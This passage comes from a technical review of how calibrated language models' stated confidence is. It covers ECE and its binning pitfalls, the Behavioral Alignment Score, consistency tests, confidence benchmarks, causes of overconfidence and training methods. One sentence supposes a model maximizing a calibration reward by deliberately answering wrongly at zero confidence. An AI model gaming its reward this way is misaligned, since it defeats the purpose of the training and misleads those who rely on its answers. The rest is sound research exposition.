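Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, describes a study in which models were given a panel of market data and asked whether a price would rise. Over 257 answers, the ECE was 0.079 with 5 bins, 0.211 with 10 and 0.208 with 15. The same answers therefore appear fairly well calibrated with 5 bins but poorly calibrated with 10 or 15.

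The likely reason is that the errors ran in opposite directions on the two sides of 50%. When the models stated 35% to 45%, prices rose in 66.7% of cases, and when they stated 55% to 65%, prices rose in 35.3%. A wide bin in the middle of the scale pools some of these answers. With one bin for everything, the ECE would have been only 0.015, since the average stated probability was 49.1% and prices rose 50.6% of the time. (The small drop between 10 and 15 bins does not contradict the rule about merging, because 10 bins are not a merged version of 15.)

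Errors can cancel among cases that received the same stated number, even when each number has its own bin. The employer who always states 1/3 gives too low a number for every student with a letter and too high a number for every student without one. These errors cancel exactly, so the calibration error is zero however the bins are chosen.

### Small samples and chance

Narrower bins reduce cancellation, but each then holds fewer cases, which increases the upward bias that chance gives the ECE. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the observed frequency in a bin of n cases misses the true probability p by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on average. If N cases spread evenly over B bins and p is similar throughout, a perfect model gets an ECE of roughly

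0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × B / N)

Doubling the number of bins raises this figure by about 40%, and halving the figure takes four times as many cases. With 257 independent answers and probabilities near 1/2, the figure is about 0.06 for 5 bins, 0.08 for 10 and 0.10 for 15. On that basis, the market study's 0.079 is little more than chance would produce, while its 0.211 and 0.208 are well above that level.

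But the answers were not independent, because the twelve models answered questions about the same 40 events and agreed about 90% of the time. If all the answers about each event were identical, there would be only 40 independent outcomes. With ten bins of four events each, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.19. The binned figures alone are therefore weak evidence for or against good calibration.

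Aggarwal handles this dependence by resampling whole events to compute his confidence intervals, and he bases his conclusion on scores that don't use bins. The answers had a Brier score of 0.281, which is 0.031 worse (95% interval 0.008 to 0.056) than stating 50% every time. This is better evidence than any of the three ECE figures that the stated probabilities were poor.

Other remedies still measure calibration error but estimate it differently. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* subtracts an approximation of the bias. A researcher can also let the data determine the groups, as Aggarwal does with isotonic regression, which fits the frequencies with the best curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. He then splits the Brier score of 0.281 into a miscalibration of 0.039, a discrimination of 0.008 and an uncertainty of 0.250.

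This method removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but it assumes that the frequency of the outcome never falls as the stated probability rises, and in the market data it often fell. The method also doesn't remove the effect of chance. The fitted curve follows accidental patterns in the outcomes, so even a perfect forecaster will usually show some miscalibration. Whichever estimate it uses, a small study should therefore report the number of independent outcomes and the ECE that chance alone would give.

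### From calibrated probabilities to decisions

Calibration does have a direct connection with good decisions. Let u(a, Z) be the payoff of action a when the outcome is Z, and consider any policy that chooses its action from the stated probability C alone. If C is calibrated, then among the cases with a given C the event happens with frequency C. The policy's expected payoff in those cases is

C × u(a, 1) + (1 − C) × u(a, 0)

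This is also the expected payoff of action a for someone who believes C, and the best response is by definition the action that maximizes it. The best response is therefore optimal at every value of C, so no other policy that uses only C can do better overall. In the letter game, an employer with calibrated numbers should hire whenever the number is above 1/2.

The restriction to policies that see only C matters because an employer who sees only the number 1/3 is right to hire nobody, even though she could earn 1/15 per student by using the letters. She cannot tell from calibration that she is missing anything.

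When the numbers are only roughly calibrated, the ECE still limits the employer's loss. Suppose she hires at a stated 0.6 when the true frequency is 0.45. She loses 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 per student, compared with hiring nobody. Her loss at any stated number is at most twice the gap between that number and the frequency, so her average loss over all students is at most twice the ECE. The loss may be smaller, since an error causes no loss when the stated number and the frequency are on the same side of 1/2, which is why the employer who states 0.7 and 0.1 earns as much as the one with perfect numbers. The bound holds for an ECE computed with a separate group for each stated number. It can fail if the ECE is computed with wide bins, because errors within a bin can cancel.

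All of this assumes that the action depends on the stated number. Calibration guarantees that 5/9 of the students rated at 5/9 are strong, but not that 5/9 of the students the model hires are. Of the 90 students, 54 have a letter, and 30 of those are strong and 24 weak. A model that states 5/9 for all 54 but hires only the strong ones earns 30/90, or 1/3 per student. A model that states the same numbers but hires only the weak ones loses 24/90, or 0.27 per student. Both models have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.148.

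A model can do better by departing from the best response to its stated belief if information in the letters affects its choices but not that stated belief. A mismatch between belief and action can therefore also mean that the stated belief is incomplete.

Models may well act on something other than the confidence they state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* strengthened or suppressed confidence signals inside models to change how often they declined to answer. Such signals can influence a decision without being accurately reported in the text. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) proposes an external test, which changes the penalty for a wrong answer and checks whether the model, without further training, changes when it abstains. A model that acted on its stated confidence would answer only at higher confidence as the penalty rose.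 ECE cannot replace either kind of test because its formula does not include the model's actions.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) scores stated probabilities by the choices they would lead to. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) consider a user who can accept a model's answer or abstain. The user gains 1 by accepting a correct answer, gains 0 by abstaining, and loses t/(1 − t) by accepting a wrong answer, where t is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more cautious users. With these payoffs, the user should accept if the probability of a correct answer is at least t. The loss from accepting a wrong answer is 1 at t = 1/2, as in the letter game, and 2 at t = 2/3.

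The score assumes that the user accepts whenever the stated confidence s is at least t, and it averages the payoff over all values of t. The result for one answer is

s if the answer is correct, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A correct answer stated at 0.99 therefore scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores about −1.4 at a stated 0.9 and about −3.6 at 0.99. If the true probability of a correct answer is p, the expected score for a stated probability s is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). This is highest when s equals p, so BAS rewards a model for stating the true probability, as the Brier score does.

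The BAS is also higher when the stated posteriors are more informative. If we treat "strong" as the correct answer and hiring as acceptance, the employer who always states 1/3 gets a BAS of 0.063, and the employer with the reference posteriors gets 0.117. The difference is the letters' average value to employers whose tolerance for bad hires is spread evenly over the whole range.

BAS treats underconfidence and overconfidence differently. An underconfident model makes the user miss some correct answers, while an overconfident one makes the user accept harmful wrong ones. Wu and colleagues found that two models had nearly the same ECE on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but different BAS values. Llama 3.3 had an ECE of 68.1% and a BAS of −2.97, while a medium-sized Mistral model had an ECE of 68.8% and a BAS of −1.26. Llama 3.3 scored lower on BAS because it gave more of its wrong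 answers with nearly full confidence.

The drawback of this sensitivity is that a single wrong answer stated with near-certain confidence can dominate the score (*Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, 2026). The penalty for a wrong answer stated at 100% would be infinite, so Wu and colleagues cap the confidence at 0.9999, which limits the penalty to about 8.2. A cap of 0.999999 would raise that limit to about 12.8. Language models tend to state round numbers, often 100, so comparisons between them depend partly on the cap.

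The same paper's example of two models with equal ECE and unequal BAS uses the name ECE for a different quantity. It averages the distance between each stated probability and its outcome without first grouping the cases. That average favours exaggeration. In the letter game, it falls from 0.296 for the reference posteriors to 0.267 for an employer who states 1 for every student with a letter. The SimpleQA comparison is better evidence that ECE and BAS can disagree.

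BAS measures how useful a model's stated numbers would be to someone who followed them. It doesn't measure what the model does, so a model with an excellent BAS could still act without using those numbers.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

ECE also does not measure whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other. Suppose an employer is asked separately for the probability that a student is strong and the probability that he is weak. She always answers 1/3 to the first question. She answers 4/9 to the second if the student has a letter and 1 if he does not. Each set of answers is perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 7/9 for every student with a letter and 4/3 for every student without one. Her decision about a student with a letter would depend on which question she was asked, because a 1/3 probability that he is strong is a reason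 not to hire him, while a 4/9 probability that he is weak is a reason to hire him.

Contradictions like this violate the axioms of probability and can cost money. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6 should be willing to pay 0.70 for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true, and 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it is false. If she buys both, she pays 1.30 and gets back 1 whether or not the claim is true.

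Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested for such contradictions on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. They asked in separate queries whether a given label applied and whether it did not, and checked whether the two probabilities added up to 1. When Qwen3.8-27B stated the probabilities in text, their sum differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. In 57 of the 480 pairs, both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted or rejected both the statement and its negation. Only 11.9% of pairs had sums that were off by more than 0.1, but those were often off by a lot. When they instead read the probabilities from the model's first token, the average difference was 0.293. Part of the incoherence therefore comes from how the researcher obtains the probabilities.

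They ran further checks on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The probabilities of the three labels should add up to 1, but Jev's added up to 1.14 on average. This check can expose a calibration error without known outcomes, because exactly one of the three labels applies and the average probability per label should therefore be 1/3. Jev's average was 0.38.

Axiom tests therefore suit questions whose answers nobody knows yet. They also find contradictions in individual cases that would average out in an ECE. However, Li, He and Li used a single wording for each kind of question, so some of the contradictions may reflect sensitivity to phrasing in general rather than a particular difficulty with logic. They also note that a model can pass all their checks without knowing anything, by answering 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question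 about its complement. Similarly, the employer who states 1/3 for "strong" and 2/3 for "weak" whatever the evidence has no contradictions and an ECE of 0, so detecting that she ignores the evidence still requires a measure of discrimination.

### What ECE is still good for

ECE remains useful for deciding whether to take stated probabilities at face value. It is in the same units as the probabilities, so an ECE of 0.20 means that they differ from observed frequencies by 20 percentage points on average. The Brier score can't be read this way, because most of it usually comes from uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. ECE also detects uniformly inflated probabilities, which AUROC misses, and it doesn't require a reference posterior.

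Once chance is ruled out, a large ECE is more informative than a small one, because it shows that a user should correct the model's stated probabilities before relying on them. A small ECE is informative only alongside a measure of discrimination, and even then it describes the stated probabilities, not the model's actions. Many developers currently publish no calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

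## Question-answering tests of stated confidence

Most measurements of stated confidence come from question answering, where the model states the probability that its own answer is correct.

### Two early results

When Lin and colleagues published their study in 2022, they knew of no earlier model that had stated calibrated probabilities for its own answers. They generated many types of arithmetic problems and measured how often GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, solved each type. They then trained it further on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, each labeled with a confidence equal to the model's success rate on that type of problem. An easy problem of a mostly hard type therefore also got a low confidence.

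They tested the trained model on new types of problem. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its stated confidence was off by 16.4 percentage points on average (in effect, an ECE with equal-count bins). A probability computed from the tokens of the answer was off by 33.7 points, and a constant forecast chosen on the training problems was off by 31.1. The model had learned to recognize some differences in difficulty. The constant forecast did better on multiplication and division, where it was off by only 8.5 points and stated confidence was off by 19.0, because those problems were not much harder for GPT-3 than the training problems.

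By 2023 the most widely used chatbots had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the replies that people prefer. Some studies suggested that this training damaged the calibration of token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023) asked five such models to state a confidence, without training them to do so. The researchers could not get token probabilities from many of these models, so they estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. The table gives the ECE of GPT-4 on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

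| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that stated confidence often halves the ECE. When GPT-4 gave a single guess, the ECE fell by that much only on TriviaQA, and by 8% and 21% on the other two sets. The reductions were consistently large when the prompt instead asked for four guesses with a probability for each. This may help for the same reason that considering alternatives helps overconfident people. The result also varied by model, and Claude 1's single-guess confidence had a higher ECE than its sampled probability on two of the three sets.

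Later work suggests that the comparison between stated confidence and token probability depends on how token probability is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The change of text also changed which measure had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Averaged over all 20, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.433 and token probability about 0.31 in either context, so the advantage that Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence does not hold for these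 smaller models.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) raises a more basic objection to such comparisons. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 60% chance of being right. It will get the most questions right by giving that answer every time, so its probability of producing the answer should be 100%, even though the answer still has a 60% chance of being correct. On this argument, a gap between the two probabilities does not show that either is wrong.

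### ConfidenceBench

Stated confidence is practical to use because researchers can obtain it from any chatbot. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare 15 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions are divided equally among spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of exact words from well-known texts, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

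The model must choose one of four options and give the probability that its choice is correct as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options, which ties the scale to frequencies. The researchers counted a refusal or an unreadable reply as a random answer with a confidence of 25%. Guessing every answer and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows some of the models' results, averaged over three runs, and those of one human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

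| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The two models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, although a more accurate model starts with an advantage on this measure. If Gemini had stated its overall accuracy of 82.7% as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. The same calculation gives 0.182 for Opus. The confidences the models stated improved on these scores by 0.040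 for Gemini and 0.079 for Opus, so Opus's confidence did more to distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes.

Opus also had a lower ECE than Gemini, and GPT-5 Standard's was slightly lower still. These differences are small for a test of 200 questions, on which even a perfectly calibrated model could get an ECE of several hundredths by chance. The gap is wider on a smoothed calibration error that needs no bins, at 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are better evidence that accuracy doesn't determine calibration. They answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was twice as high.

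Models were underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others. On the unknowable questions, strong models usually stated 25% confidence, although they guessed correctly far more often than that. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and the wording of texts. More reasoning improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but the score was slightly worse, at 0.121, at high effort.

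Overconfidence was much greater on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated its probability of success for each conjecture and then tried to prove or refute it. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that already had a solution or were not clearly formulated. The model's average stated probability for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

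The stated probabilities were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, though nine successes are too few to estimate this precisely. The model had picked the problems by its own confidence, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimates. The gap between its stated confidence and its success rate would probably be smaller on conjectures someone else had chosen.

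On some tasks, models' stated confidence is not even higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so stated confidence was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

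### Proposed causes of overconfidence

One explanation is that developers do not explicitly train language models to state their confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) starts from this observation and proposes training them to do so with a proper scoring rule.

Existing training may also reward confident wording. RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a second network that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how five reward models score expressions of uncertainty. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, adding an expression of uncertainty to a wrong answer raised its score in only 2.4% to 37.6% of cases, depending on the reward model. A language model trained on such scores would learn to leave out expressions of uncertainty even when its answers were wrong. These results don't show how much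 of any chatbot's overconfidence comes from this incentive.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, find a similar incentive in the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests penalize admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing. This explains why models answer when they should abstain. It explains less directly why a model would state 95% confidence in a guess, since models are not asked for a number in most of these tests.

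A third line of research looks for the cause of overconfidence inside the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small group of components that raise stated confidence in instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow instructions. These components respond to the answer the model has settled on, largely regardless of whether it is correct, and they are much the same across question sets. The paper suggests that instruction tuning may have strengthened them, but it did not compare instruction-tuned models with models that lacked this training.

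*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found behaviour that fits this account. On scientific questions, instruction-tuned models mostly stated a few high confidence values, which did not correlate with accuracy. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did slightly better. These explanations are compatible, and none of the studies measures how much each cause contributes.

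### The internal signal of accuracy

A model that states 95% confidence for right and wrong answers alike may still contain information that distinguishes them. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such information in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the several thousand numbers that represent a model's internal activity at one layer. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would solve a question over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

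The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of possible activity. The cosine similarity of the two probes' directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Moving the activity along the accuracy direction therefore raises the predicted success rate but barely changes the predicted stated confidence.

Two probes could be orthogonal even if the information they read overlaps, because many different sets of weights may predict the same quantity well. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared groups of ten predictive directions for each quantity. The average angle between the groups was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with about 79.1° for random groups of the same size. The information about accuracy seems to be largely separate from whatever determines the stated confidence, at least in models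 of this size.

They then tested whether steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activity as it writes, could change the stated number. They got the pattern by subtracting the average activity behind low-confidence replies from the average behind high-confidence replies to the same questions. On mathematics problems, steering moved the average stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the steering's direction and strength.

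To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, and chose the steering strength that produced this confidence on average. The ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. These are reductions by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, although the paper's summary gives a range of 4 to 7.

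The method has practical limits. The researchers averaged 50 stated confidences per question and compared the average with the success rate over 50 attempts, so a user who asked once would get a noisier number. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity and a set of questions with known answers, and a developer who had both could display the probe's estimate instead. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model can remain poorly calibrated even when it already has much of the information it needs.

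Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy are less aligned when a model rates its confidence and solves the problem in the same reply. The cosine similarity between them was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it did both. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it stated its confidence. Asking the model to do both tasks may itself cause the effect.

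### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues used the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A correct answer stated with full confidence gets 1, a wrong one stated with full confidence gets −1, and a wrong one stated with zero confidence gets 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model can therefore increase its expected reward both by finding answers that are more likely to be correct and by stating its confidence honestly. Without the first term, it could get the maximum reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0.

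The researchers add a stage of supervised training beforehand, called CalibSFT, to counter the shortage of low confidences noted earlier. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each with a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that response (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, its correct responses get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the model's success rate.

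Many questions are so easy or so hard that 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore select an equal number of responses for each target value, so that the model trains across the whole scale. It learns to state confidence from every response but learns reasoning only from correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. The training used only mathematics.

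| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then the same reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

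Rewarding correctness alone hardly changed the model's overconfidence. The reward for confidence more than halved the ECE on mathematics, and adding CalibSFT reduced it further without lowering accuracy. AUROC on these benchmarks also rose with the confidence reward, although it had not improved during training. The gains outside mathematics were smaller, and an ECE of 0.182 is still large. CalibSFT alone reduced the ECE on non-mathematics questions but worsened discrimination, which suggests that the model mostly learned to state lower confidence on them. CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC when combined with the four other reinforcement learning methods tested.

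A smaller experiment failed because it had too few examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers on a set of trivia questions. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching it wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. He registered the procedure and success criteria before collecting any results.

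The training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment had to stop under the registered rules. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, an unplanned run that he reports as exploratory. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with randomly reassigned confidences got 0.501, so the improvement came from the match between answers and confidences. But the model now stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was 49.7%, still lower than before training.

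### No action apart from the answer

In all these tests, the model states its confidence in its own answer, and no further decision depends on that confidence. ConfidenceBench requires an answer to every question, so giving an answer with 30% confidence is not inconsistent, provided that no other option seems more likely. In this format, only a confidence below 25% would be a clear contradiction, because it would imply that one of the other three options was a better choice. Khaitan and colleagues likewise had the model work on every conjecture, whatever probability it had stated.

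Testing whether a model acts on its stated confidence would require giving it a separate choice, such as whether to answer or abstain when errors carry a known penalty.

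## Tests against a known Bayesian posterior

An experimenter who knows the reference posterior can score each stated belief individually, without waiting for outcomes. The experimenter can also vary the strength of the evidence and check whether the model's stated belief moves further when the evidence is stronger, which the expected calibration error does not measure.

### Measuring the distance between two beliefs

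With several possible states, the experimenter needs a single number for the gap between two distributions p and q. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ | p_i − q_i |

Suppose a model in the employer's role states 0.8 for "strong" and 0.2 for "weak" after a letter, when the reference posterior is 5/9 and 4/9. Each probability is off by about 0.244, so the total variation distance is also 0.244. The expected payoff of any action differs between the two beliefs by at most this distance times the range from the worst payoff to the best. Payoffs here range from −1 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 0.49. Hiring reaches this limit, with an expected payoff of 0.60 under the stated belief and 0.11 under the reference posterior.

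The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint m, which is (0.68, 0.32) in the example:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.05, and its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.22. Both are 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs with no state in common. Between those extremes, the divergence is always smaller than the distance, so interpreting a paper's value requires knowing which of the two it reports.

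Unlike total variation, the Jensen–Shannon distance is larger for the same error when the evidence rules a state out. If the reference posterior for a student without a letter is 0 and the model states 0.24, the total variation distance is again 0.24, but the Jensen–Shannon distance rises to 0.36.

### LifeEval

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* takes its reference probabilities from US life tables. In its LifeEval test, the prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess of k and a radius of r years, the correct probability is

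Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

where S_i is the chance that someone of that sex who has reached the given age lives to age i, and q_i is the chance of dying at that age. The calculation uses the model's own guess. A poor guess therefore lowers the correct probability, but the model can still be well calibrated if it states that lower figure.

Across 11 models, the average stated probability was too high for the 1-year radius (34.2%, when the correct figure was 9.6%) and too low for the 20-year radius (80.5%, when the correct figure was 92.0%). Psychologists have found the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people. Both errors can have a single cause, because probabilities that change too little with difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

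The table shows five of the models. The slope is the increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty, and a slope near 1 means stated confidence hardly fell as questions got harder.

| | Average correct probability | Average stated probability | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
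| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The best possible guesses would have had an average probability of 56.8%, so all five models guessed ages almost equally well. They differed in how accurately they stated the probability that their guesses were right. The five reasoning models in the study had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models' stated probabilities also correlated more closely with the correct ones (0.94 against 0.48).

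Some models may have memorized the life tables during training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in every answer, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7's ECE was still low. A model could use the tables without mentioning them, so this check cannot rule out memorization. But the hard-easy effect remained among the 4,188 answers that showed no sign of the tables. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the gap between the two groups suggests that the chat models' results are a poor guide to newer systems.

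### Beliefs about an opponent's cards

In LifeEval, the model states one belief after seeing one piece of evidence, whereas in a card game evidence keeps arriving and varies in strength. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B about its opponent's hand in heads-up (two-player) poker. They compared each belief with a card-only posterior, computed by counting the hands the opponent could hold given the visible cards, and a strategy-aware posterior, which also updates on the opponent's actions.

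The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, by a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.014 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.017). This difference is statistically clear but very small, and it doesn't show that the model counted the cards correctly, because its beliefs were far from both references. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the reference figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, the failure to account for how common each state is.

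The updates were no better. They were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the updates that Bayes' rule required was only about 0.06. The model's stated beliefs shifted by roughly the same large amount whether the evidence was strong or weak. Ilanyan and Jain call this pattern "belief inertia", although the model was not slow to update. The result covers one model, released in 2024, in one game.

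### Whose prior and whose likelihood?

A difference between a model's stated posterior and the experimenter's may come from different assumptions rather than a mistake. Suppose the prompt in the letter game omits the rate at which the professor recommends weak students. An employer who assumes a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.4 should state a posterior of 0.38 after a letter. Her answer is 0.17 below the experimenter's 5/9, even though she has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

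A test can most directly rule out differing assumptions by stating the prior and the likelihoods in the prompt. LifeEval relies on public statistics instead, which leave a little room for disagreement. The tables apply one year's death rates to a whole lifetime, but a 25-year-old may benefit from later improvements in medicine. Still, no reasonable view of future medicine would turn an average chance of 9.6% into 34.2%. In the poker study, the deck determines the card-only posterior, but the strategy-aware posterior also depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays, and a model could reasonably make different ones.

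Researchers can also compute the reference posterior from the model's own assumptions. They ask the model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the state is true and if it is false, apply Bayes' rule to these answers, and compare the result with the model's stated posterior. This tests only whether the stated posterior is consistent with the model's assumptions, so the employer who assumed a rate of 0.8 would get a perfect score.

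This design answers the objection, but it tests consistency rather than accuracy, so a model with absurd assumptions can pass. It also treats every error in the model's likelihoods as an error in its posterior. If a model rounds the probability of the evidence in the true state from 2% to 1%, the computed posterior odds of that state are halved.

Asking a model for its prior and likelihoods can also change the posterior it then states. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, both before and after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when the questions about likelihoods came first, while the median was 95% when those questions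 came last.

In this experiment both models' posteriors were close to those computed from their own answers. But the models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 100% for any prior above 0. The task therefore did not test whether the models could weigh a prior against imperfect evidence.

### Diabetes records and the cost of more evidence

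A harder test used medical records, where no single fact settles the diagnosis. In the first version of *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) randomly split each patient's measurements from a diabetes dataset into two parts. Seven models gave a probability of diabetes from one part, then a new one after seeing the rest. The researchers also obtained the models' likelihoods for the added measurements and computed the posterior that Bayes' rule required.

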